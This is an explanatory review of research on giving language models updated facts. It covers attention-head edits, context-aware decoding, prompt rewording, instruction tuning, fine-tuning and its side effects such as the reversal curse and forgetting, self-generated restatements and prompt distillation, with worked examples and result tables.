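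*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results but found problems with the test set. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so nearly half may have involved no conflict. Removing these made little difference, and the model still copied the false answer 95% of the time. A larger problem was that over half the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, whose names often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator". The head edit worked much less well on most other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the most effective edits of this kind raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

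### Heads that switch roles

A small change in how the prompt contradicts what the model learned can reverse what an attention head does. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built ParaConflict, a test set covering six kinds of fact, from world capitals to company founders. Each question comes with no false information, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph that supports the false answer.

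Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2b prompts containing one false sentence and found the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a paragraph. The table shows how much the probability of the prompt's answer changed.

| Head removed (layer, number) | One false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
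| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the prompt's answer in one case and hurt it in the other. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", but heads whose removal helps the prompt's answer would be memory heads in the sense used above. The reversal is the same under either name.)

A head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, and a paragraph in the prompt changes that input. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified two-layer network that learns both to recall facts and to copy from the prompt. One second-layer head does both, but it needs a first-layer head's help to copy. Removing the first-layer head makes the second-layer head switch to recall. A method that had marked both as context heads would then delete the head that now supplies the memorised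 answer.

Edits can also undo each other. Li and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much removing each one helped Gemma-2b give the memorised answer despite a misleading paragraph. Removing the top-ranked head raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. The probability was 0.24 with three heads removed, but only 0.14 with ten.

A developer who finds a memory head on one set of prompts therefore can't assume that suppressing it will make a correction more effective on another set. In their study of contradictions within the weights, Pham and colleagues looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general and found no evidence of any.

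Li and colleagues' method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), is designed to avoid both problems. It uses as few as four examples to select only attention heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict. The program saves those heads' outputs while the model processes the prompt once, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Because the outputs are saved before any edits are made, earlier edits don't distort the signals used for later ones. Like the other head edits, JuICE requires access to the network's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually lack.

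### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding leaves the network alone and changes the scores that come out of it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each new token, once with the supplied text (the context) and once with only the question. They then combine the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

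The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and at a = 0 the model answers as usual. The more the context raised a token's score, the more the rule adds to it. Suppose the context states that Keir Starmer is prime minister, the question asks who holds the office, and a is 0.5.

| Answer | With context | Without context | Calculation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.75 |
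| Sunak | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 4.0 | 1.75 |

The context cut Sunak's lead from 3.5 to 0.5, which was not enough to change the answer. The rule extends this shift far enough for Starmer to win. Starmer's lead is −0.5 + 3a, so any a above one sixth changes the answer to Starmer.

The same arithmetic can do harm when the model's memory is right and the prompt is wrong. Suppose a hoax page says that Rome is the capital of France. "Paris" scores 2.5 with the page and 4.0 without it, and "Rome" scores 2.0 with the page and 0.5 without it. Without the rule, the model would read the page and still answer "Paris". With a = 0.5, "Rome" gets 2.75 and "Paris" 1.75, so the model answers "Rome". Nothing in the scores distinguishes this case from the correction about Starmer.

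The subtraction can also favour a word that fits neither source. A token that scores −1.0 with the context and −10.0 without it gets an adjusted score of 3.5 and beats Starmer, although the model gave it a probability of only about 2% with the context. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this effect. Developers can prevent it by excluding tokens that had a low probability before the subtraction.

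Shi and colleagues tested the rule with a = 1 on NQ-Swap, the name-swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues made from Natural Questions. The share of answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B. For the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had already been instruction-tuned (trained on examples of requests and good responses), it rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. LLaMA with the rule still did far worse than FLAN-T5 without it, though the comparison is uneven because FLAN-T5 had seen Natural Questions in training. On the original passages, where the names were correct, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with the rule.

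These results suggest that the rule helps most with models that often ignore the prompt. Most of the current models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments already followed a lone contradicting sentence, so the rule has little to fix in simple cases. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which reimplemented the method, also notes that running the model twice doubles the computation.

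In 2025, Li and colleagues compared several of these methods on NQ-Swap. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage. The PH3 row shows the version that used 200 examples to find heads.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.7 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Written instruction | 40.9 | 39.6 | 33.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
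| PH3 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 25.3 |
| JuICE | 58.4 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

JuICE scored highest on all three models, but on Llama3-8B a written instruction scored within two points of it. JuICE's average lead across five datasets was much larger, mostly because of tasks unlike factual correction. In one of these, the model has to finish a proverb with an unusual word, and JuICE scored 75.4% on Llama3-8B against 33.1% for context-aware decoding. All three models were base models, without instruction tuning, so an instruction would probably have helped more with the models people normally use.

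Later methods vary the strength of the adjustment instead of always pushing towards the context. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues for this because the quality of the context varies. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested what happens when the context is wrong. For each model, they picked out facts it got right under all three wordings of a question and facts it got wrong under all three, then supplied correct or false passages. When the model's own answer was right and the passage was false, existing decoding methods gave the right answer less than 6% of the time.

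Their alternative, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares how confident the model is with and without the context. If the model is more confident with the context, the method amplifies the context's effect, much as Shi and colleagues do. Otherwise it blends the model's scores with and without the context. This raised the share of correct answers in the false-passage cases to between 16% and 33%, without lowering it when the passage was right.

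But a model can be confident about a fact that is out of date. If Starmer and Sunak are the only candidates in the worked example, the model gives Sunak 97% without the context and 62% with it. It is more confident without the context, so Adaptive Regime Routing would blend the two sets of scores. Sunak leads in both, so he wins under any blend. The method would therefore keep the outdated answer even though the prompt corrects it, just as it keeps a correct answer when the prompt contains a hoax.

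### Changing the wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt requires no access to the model's scores or weights. One approach is to attribute the fact to a source and ask what the source says, as in "According to the government's website, Keir Starmer is prime minister. According to the website, who is prime minister?" Zhou and colleagues proposed such prompts in 2023. Shi and colleagues objected that these prompts worked only with large instruction-tuned models, but that limitation matters less now that most people use such models.

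Attribution is less suited to propagation. A website that names the prime minister may not give his wife's birthplace, so asking what the website says won't get the model to answer "London". The question has to ask for the birthplace itself and leave the model to combine the website's statement with other knowledge. Li and colleagues tested instructions, and Sun and colleagues tested repetition and explanations of the conflict, but neither tested attribution.

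Repeating the passage helped the models in that study about as much as an explanation did. When the task called for a model's own knowledge, repetition also drew it towards the passage less than explanations did. A developer who wants to strengthen a correction could therefore try stating it twice before writing an argument for it.

A detailed statement of the new fact may work better than a brief one. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, and the probability of the prompt's answer rose in all 31 models they tested. Their passages repeated and elaborated false claims, but a true correction could also include supporting detail, such as the date of Starmer's appointment and the election that led to it.

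The form of the question also matters. Dotsinski and colleagues changed the end of Ortu and colleagues' prompt from "iPhone was developed by" to "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". In GPT-2 small, this raised the share of true answers from 5% to 49.8%, slightly more than editing the two heads did with the original wording. The original prompt ended by repeating the start of an earlier sentence, so the model could complete it by copying. Replacing "Redefine" with words such as "Verify" or "Fact Check" had little effect, and the share of true answers stayed between 1.9% and 6.4%.

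A test question that repeats the correction's wording can make the correction look more successful than it is, which is another reason to rephrase the question. Rewording had a smaller effect in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training a model to follow its context

Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what the prompt asks. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model's reliance on facts in the prompt first rises during this training and then falls, while scores on standard benchmarks continue to improve. A developer who chooses the version with the best benchmark scores may therefore choose one that is worse at using corrections than an earlier version.

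In their explanation, some training examples can be answered only from the supplied text, and early in training these teach the model to read it. In others, the text repeats what the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Once the model has learned the first kind, the second kind has more influence on the rest of training and rewards answers from memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) draws on this account and adds training examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory, so the model can get the expected answer only from the passage.

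*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families and found a similar loss, but only for some prompts. The tuned models followed a short false statement much less often than their base versions. With a coherent passage, the difference nearly disappeared, and both versions followed the false claim 88% to 100% of the time. Part of the loss came from answers that matched neither the prompt's claim nor the learned fact. The base Gemma model gave no such answers, while the tuned version gave them on 48 prompts. Some of this resistance was desirable because the statements were false, but tuned models might also resist a true correction given in one short sentence. The effect is not universal. Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory in general.

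Training examples that require the prompt are also scarce. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) scored the conversations in three instruction-tuning datasets by how much each response depended on the user's text, and found few that depended on it strongly. It then added a marker to those few during training, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with using the prompt. This improved results on tasks that depend on supplied text, such as finding a fact in a long document and answering questions about a passage.

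Training only on such tasks can damage other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on datasets whose answers come from a supplied text. The model became more faithful to its context, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Its responses also became much shorter, which could have lowered the scores by itself, but the scores still dropped considerably among responses of similar length.

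## Fine-tuning on a plain statement of the fact

Fine-tuning puts a correction into a model's weights, and the simplest training text is the fact itself: "The UK prime minister is Keir Starmer." (As before, the examples assume it is September 2025.) With enough repetition, most models learn to complete that sentence. They may still give the old answer when asked about the fact in other words, and the training can damage their knowledge of other things.

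### What gradient descent does with one sentence

In fine-tuning, as in the original training, the model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. The loss is the sum of −ln p over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

Suppose that after "The UK prime minister is", the model assigns 90% to Sunak, 5% to Starmer and 5% to all other names. If each name counts as one word, the loss for Starmer, the correct name, is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Gradient descent pushes the correct name's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the name's probability, and pushes every other name's score down in proportion to its own p. The push is +0.95 for Starmer and −0.90 for Sunak, so training lowers Sunak's score even though the text never mentions him. Once Starmer reaches 95%, the loss is only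 0.05 and the pushes are close to zero.

These pushes apply to what follows that one opening. Other questions about the same fact need something else:

| Question | Correct answer | What the training sentence contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The UK prime minister is … | Keir Starmer | Trains this directly |
| Who heads the British government? | Keir Starmer | Trains the answer, but after different words |
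| Which office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister | Makes "prime minister" likelier after "The UK", not after "Keir Starmer" |
| Where was the prime minister's spouse born? | London | Never mentions London or the spouse |

Training can still affect the other questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe this spillover with a simplified model of how a network stores facts:

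change in an answer's score on another prompt = step size × push on that answer × overlap

The overlap measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two prompts are. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to explain how learning about one place damages knowledge of another, but it may also explain why training helps with some paraphrases and not others. If the model represents "Who heads the British government?" much as it represents the training sentence, Starmer's score rises there too; otherwise, Sunak's score stays higher.

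### The reversed question

The third row of the table is an example of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues named and tested in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that all kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the right description for 0.1% of the names.

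A score near zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers also trained models on statements with the name first and measured the probability they assigned to the correct name when given the description. It was no higher than for a random name from the training set. Larger models, different training settings and a bigger dataset didn't help. Neither did adding statements about other celebrities in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible. When the statement was in the prompt, models reversed it easily.

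A similar asymmetry appears with real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities, so the model had no old answer to give. A model trained on the sentence about Starmer has probably already learned that he is leader of the opposition, which he was until July 2024. It may still describe him that way even after it learns to name him as prime minister.

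The problem persists in newer models that learn by predicting the next word. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on several such datasets and found reversal accuracy near 0%, although many of the other training facts appeared in both directions. They then preceded each full statement with a copy that had some words masked, so that the model sometimes had to predict the first name in the statement from the rest. Accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to 45.0%, but it was 0% when they never masked the first name.

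Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. The internal representation of a reversed fact was far from that of the original, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between them from a step to an unrelated fact. The models therefore learned to answer the reversed question by training on that direction, not by inferring it from the original. As an earlier remedy, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*.

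### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same set in its prompt. For the largest sets, which repeated many facts, the prompt contained only one eighth of the set.

To keep the test facts separate from what the model had learned before, they used invented words and Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. There were four datasets:

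- 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", to test reversals.
- 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to test whether the model infers that all troff are yomp.
- The celebrity descriptions, with four names to choose from for each description.
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The structure came from the real world, but the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words.

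The untrained model performed near chance on the first three tests, which confirmed that it couldn't guess the answers. The researchers scored every test by which of several statements the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

On the celebrity reversals, the model was almost always right with the documents in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did worse than guessing among the four names, which would have been right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model preferred names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description. Prompting had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons, apparently because the model had trouble using long prompts full of unfamiliar words. The model's accuracy with the documents in its prompt also fell on the celebrity reversals when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

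Fine-tuning did somewhat better on the inferences, scoring above chance but well below the prompt condition. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some inferences follow from simple association. A model that learns "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without any logical reasoning. The same association would mislead it if "some" replaced "all".

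The articles produced the clearest exception to the reversal curse. With fine-tuning alone, models answered reversed questions at above-chance rates, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" is more likely to learn that eagles are birds if it also reads that eagles have wings. By the same reasoning, training a model on a set of news reports about Starmer's government should teach it more than repeating one sentence many times. Prompting still worked better overall. Neither method did well when the documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer every other property.

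Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from its prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and separately gave it the full set of documents and asked it to write out what followed from each one. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences raised accuracy nearly to the level of prompting on the celebrity test, and above it on many of the other tests. This also helped with simple rephrasings of the training facts. Restating facts in this way is now a common training method.

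Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences helped further. Within one document, an earlier restatement of the fact can make the next one easy to predict, so its loss is low and the model learns little from it.

The advantage of the prompt depends on the model. On some tests, including the inferences, a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models. Their facts were about invented things the models knew nothing about, so the results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would keep reasoning from an old answer such as Sunak.

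### When the model knows the fact but misses the question

A wrong answer after fine-tuning can mean that the model didn't learn the fact, or that it learned the fact but can't retrieve it when asked that question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations by training two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on plain statements of the capitals of 1,000 invented countries ("The capital of A is B"). The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including plain statements, questions and label-style lines such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies were trained on the same text, which stated 1,000 new capitals about eleven times each. Any later difference in recalling the new capitals therefore had to come from the first stage.

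| How the test asks for a new capital | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Neither copy had trained on any of the last four forms in the table. Both had learned the new capitals about equally well, but the copy trained only on statements could not produce them after a colon. Training it four times as long on the new facts left its score in the last row at 0.0%. With LoRA in the second stage, it also scored 0.0%, compared with 83.6% for the copy that had seen five forms.

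The first stage helped even when its answers were false. When the researchers used one of the other forms but gave every country the wrong capital, average accuracy on the two colon forms was 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements only. Earlier training on currencies raised accuracy to 94.4%. The model had apparently learned how to respond to a form of request and could apply that to facts it learned later.

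The end of the request mattered most. Changing the list form, "- Capital of X:", to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues therefore examined the context state, the network's internal representation at the last position before the answer. When they replaced the state from the list form with the one from the statement form, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well, so the replacement state was not simply supplying the answer.

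Next, while the model trained on each new statement, they usually added a vector to its context state to move it towards the state another form would produce. They calculated these vectors from first-stage facts, so the model was never trained on a new capital in another form. After training, they tested the model without the vectors on "The capital of X:", a form whose vector they had not used. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% without added vectors in training and 10.0% with random vectors of the same size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose from 48.2% to 99.3%, although random vectors raised it to 72.2%.

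The formula for spillover suggests a plausible explanation for this. Training links the new answer to the network's state at that moment, and the learning carries over to later questions that produce a similar state. The first-stage training had made the states for different forms more alike, and the added vectors spread the learning over several states.

Most people use models already trained on many kinds of request, so scores of 0.0% should be rarer in practice. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the list form 60.3% of the time without any special first stage. All the test questions also asked for the stated fact itself, in the trained direction, so the experiment explains failures on paraphrases better than failures of reversal or propagation. When a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong, a tester can first check whether it can complete the training sentence. If it can, more repetition of that sentence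 is unlikely to help.

Being able to recall a fact doesn't guarantee that later training can build on it either. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes models trained on arbitrary labels that followed an existing relation, such as "crab" for every city in one country. The models were trained on some of the cities and tested on the others. Their success depended less on whether they could recall each city's country than on how easily a linear calculation could read the country from their internal representations.

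### Earlier comparisons with retrieval and on commercial services

Developers often cite two older studies as evidence against fine-tuning for new facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training ended. They either fine-tuned three models on the relevant Wikipedia passages or had a search program add passages to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

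| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on passages | Fine-tuned with ten paraphrases of each | Original model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca2-7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Retrieval did much better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the passages alone made Llama2 worse. The test suited retrieval, though, because the researchers had written each question from a passage in the store. Accuracy also kept rising as they added paraphrases, which suggests that the training text was part of the problem. Lampinen and colleagues later supported this by finding that fine-tuning on a wider range of restatements and inferences could match or beat putting the documents in the prompt. The 2023 comparison is therefore good evidence against training on plain text, but not against fine-tuning in general.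 Feng and colleagues have since compared the methods on newer models with TRACK.

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell to developers, using both new facts and updated ones. The new facts came from news from September 2024 and profiles of invented people. The updates were changes to medical guidelines and invented new names for functions in scikit-learn, a programming library. The code test kept only questions where the model knew the function's old name.

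They trained on question-answer pairs, then asked about each fact in another way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| Invented people, trained question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
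| Renamed functions, trained question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Renamed functions, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Medical guidelines, trained question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |

On the second kind of question, the paper reports average scores of 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. Both averages include two Gemini models that hardly learned even the questions they were trained on. Excluding those models raises the averages to about 60% and 25%, which widens the gap between new and updated facts.

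Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to displace old knowledge. That may be part of it, but the tests also differed. For new facts, the model only had to answer a reworded question, while for updates it had to write code or advise on a patient. When models had to use new facts in a similar way, they did badly too. After learning people's weights, GPT-4o mini answered questions such as "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?" correctly 30% of the time, down from 37% before training.

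Plain statements did worse than question-answer pairs as training text, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that recall depends on how closely the request resembles the training. A model could also apply a learned answer to questions it didn't fit. One model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees, and then gave the same temperature for that day in a future year. An undated training sentence about Starmer could cause the same error now that Burnham is in office.

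All five models are now well out of date. The Gemini results in particular may reflect Google's service and its default settings at the time more than fine-tuning itself.

### Damage to what the model already knew

Training on new facts can make a model wrong about old ones. In this research, "hallucination" usually means a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so it means the same thing as forgetting.

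*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model learns unknown facts more slowly than it learns to repeat known ones, and that its tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as it learns the unknown ones. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on test questions when training stopped early, and 25.8% when training continued until the model had learned them. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it is little use to someone who wants to add them.

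Two later studies reproduced the effect on other models. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When the model was trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

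To find the cause, they taught the model up to a million invented places. Some had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 with random codes. In a test with 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. A shortage of storage space would not explain this difference, since the model learned the same number of facts each time.

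The spillover formula explains how learning new facts can make a model get old ones wrong. Training a model to say that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan, because it represents the two names similarly. Many such changes together can overturn a correct answer, especially one the model gave with low confidence. By this account, one correction about Starmer should do little harm, but thousands of corrections about office-holders could make the model wrong about others who hold office.

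Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that both the make-up and the size of the training set matter. They used invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When every training example for one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on people for whom it already knew that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and on real Wikipedia facts fell too. A small set with only new examples of an attribute lowered accuracy more than the same number of new examples mixed with known ones.

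As the damage grew, the model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. Including a small amount of known material near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy. A developer training a model on new prime ministers should therefore also include some who are still in office.

In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, LoRA and penalties on large weight changes did little to stop the model forgetting known facts, and accuracy on those facts ended between 78% and 84%. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy at 93%, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, kept accuracy at 91% while the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

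Self-distillation may be less suited to corrections. The unknown facts in this study, like those in TRACK, can include ones the model gets wrong with high confidence, and the researchers did not report results for these separately. If the earlier copy assigns Sunak a 90% probability, the penalty pulls the new model back towards that answer on the sentence meant to correct it.

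## Training methods that make a learned fact usable

A model can often reason from a fact in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on a bare statement of the same fact, it can often only repeat it. Several stronger training methods use this difference by having the model work with the fact in its prompt and then training it on the resulting output.

### Restating the fact before training

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by adding restatements and inferences to the training text. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) compares different kinds of restatement, using 75 short invented news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions, and most questions test propagation. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.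 Another announces that the programming library numpy now accepts "dim" as another name for the setting "axis", and a question asks what a line of code using "dim" prints.

The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did well when the news item was in the prompt, while the two smallest struggled even then. Fine-tuning on the item alone gave poor results at every size. The researchers then had each model generate 1,024 training conversations per item in one of three ways:

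- Paraphrases restate the item in other words.
- Implications state what follows from it.
- Self-QA has the model write questions about the item, then answer them in a separate conversation with the item in the prompt.

Self-QA worked best, and in mathematics and coding it brought the larger models close to their open-book accuracy. Its training text has the same form as the test, which probably helps, since Jang and colleagues found that recall depends on how closely a request resembles the training text.

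The gap stayed wider for discoveries, records and events. In some published examples, models still gave the old answer after training. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained on paraphrases of an item in which an AI system becomes mayor of Helsinki, still named Juhana Vartiainen, a real mayor of the city. Old answers can't fully explain the wider gap, though, because many coding items also contradicted what the models had learned.

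When Park and colleagues put the news item before its restatement in the same training conversation, the models learned almost nothing because the item made the restatement easy to predict. Lampinen and colleagues reduced the same problem by splitting documents into single sentences. Anyone who generates training questions from a document should therefore leave the document out of the training examples.

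In most runs, learning a fact made the model worse, at least temporarily, at answering questions when that fact was in its prompt. Longer training often reversed this. Developers who plan to combine fine-tuning with prompting should test the model both with and without the fact in its prompt.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better restatements. Their method, SEAL, has Qwen2.5-7B write five sets of implications for each of 50 passages. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set, then tests that copy on questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt. SEAL then trains the original model on the sets that led to the best scores, so that it learns to write more like them. After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on new passages. The table shows the percentage of correct closed-book answers.

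| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

When the model learned a single passage, SEAL beat training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by less than one point, so a developer could get nearly the same result by using a stronger model to write the training text. SEAL's advantage was larger when the model learned 200 passages together. More than half the answers were still wrong, although the passages were simple enough for the model to understand when they were in its prompt.

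SEAL also needs test questions with known answers. Scoring each set of implications takes 30 to 45 seconds, so scoring the 500 sets in the two rounds one at a time would take four to six hours. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

### Distilling the prompt into the weights

Prompt distillation, also called context distillation, trains on the probabilities a language model gave to the words it could have chosen, which a written answer doesn't record. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes using the same model as both "teacher" and "student", with the document only in the teacher's prompt. Training changes the student until it answers as if it had the document too.

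Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used this method to teach models new facts. For each position in an answer, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

loss at one position = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v) / S(v))

P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, given the document, the question and the answer so far. S(v) is the student's probability, given only the question and the answer so far. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The full loss is the average of this divergence over all positions in the answer.

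Suppose the document names Starmer as prime minister, and treat each name as one token:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.60 |
| Sunak | 0.06 | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| Any other name | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The loss at this position is 2.43, but it is close to zero at a word such as "is", where the document makes little difference. Training therefore mostly changes the predictions that depend on the document. Fine-tuning on written answers instead pushes the student towards full certainty at every word, including those it already predicted well.

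Unlike the earlier copy in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, this teacher has the correction in its prompt. But the student also learns any tendency the teacher has to keep the old answer. In the earlier context-aware decoding example, the model still gave "Sunak" a 62% probability after reading the correction, so a student that copied it perfectly would answer "Sunak" too. Before distillation, it therefore helps to check that the model answers correctly with the document in its prompt.

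Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on about 200 documents from each of four sources. The model wrote 30 training questions per test question, working from the documents without access to the test. The researchers also used HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, but trained only on questions about single paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | HotpotQA |
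|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.5 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 16.7 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 78.2 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 66.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 85.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 71.1 |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.1 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Prompt distillation with retrieval | 88.4 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 86.0 |

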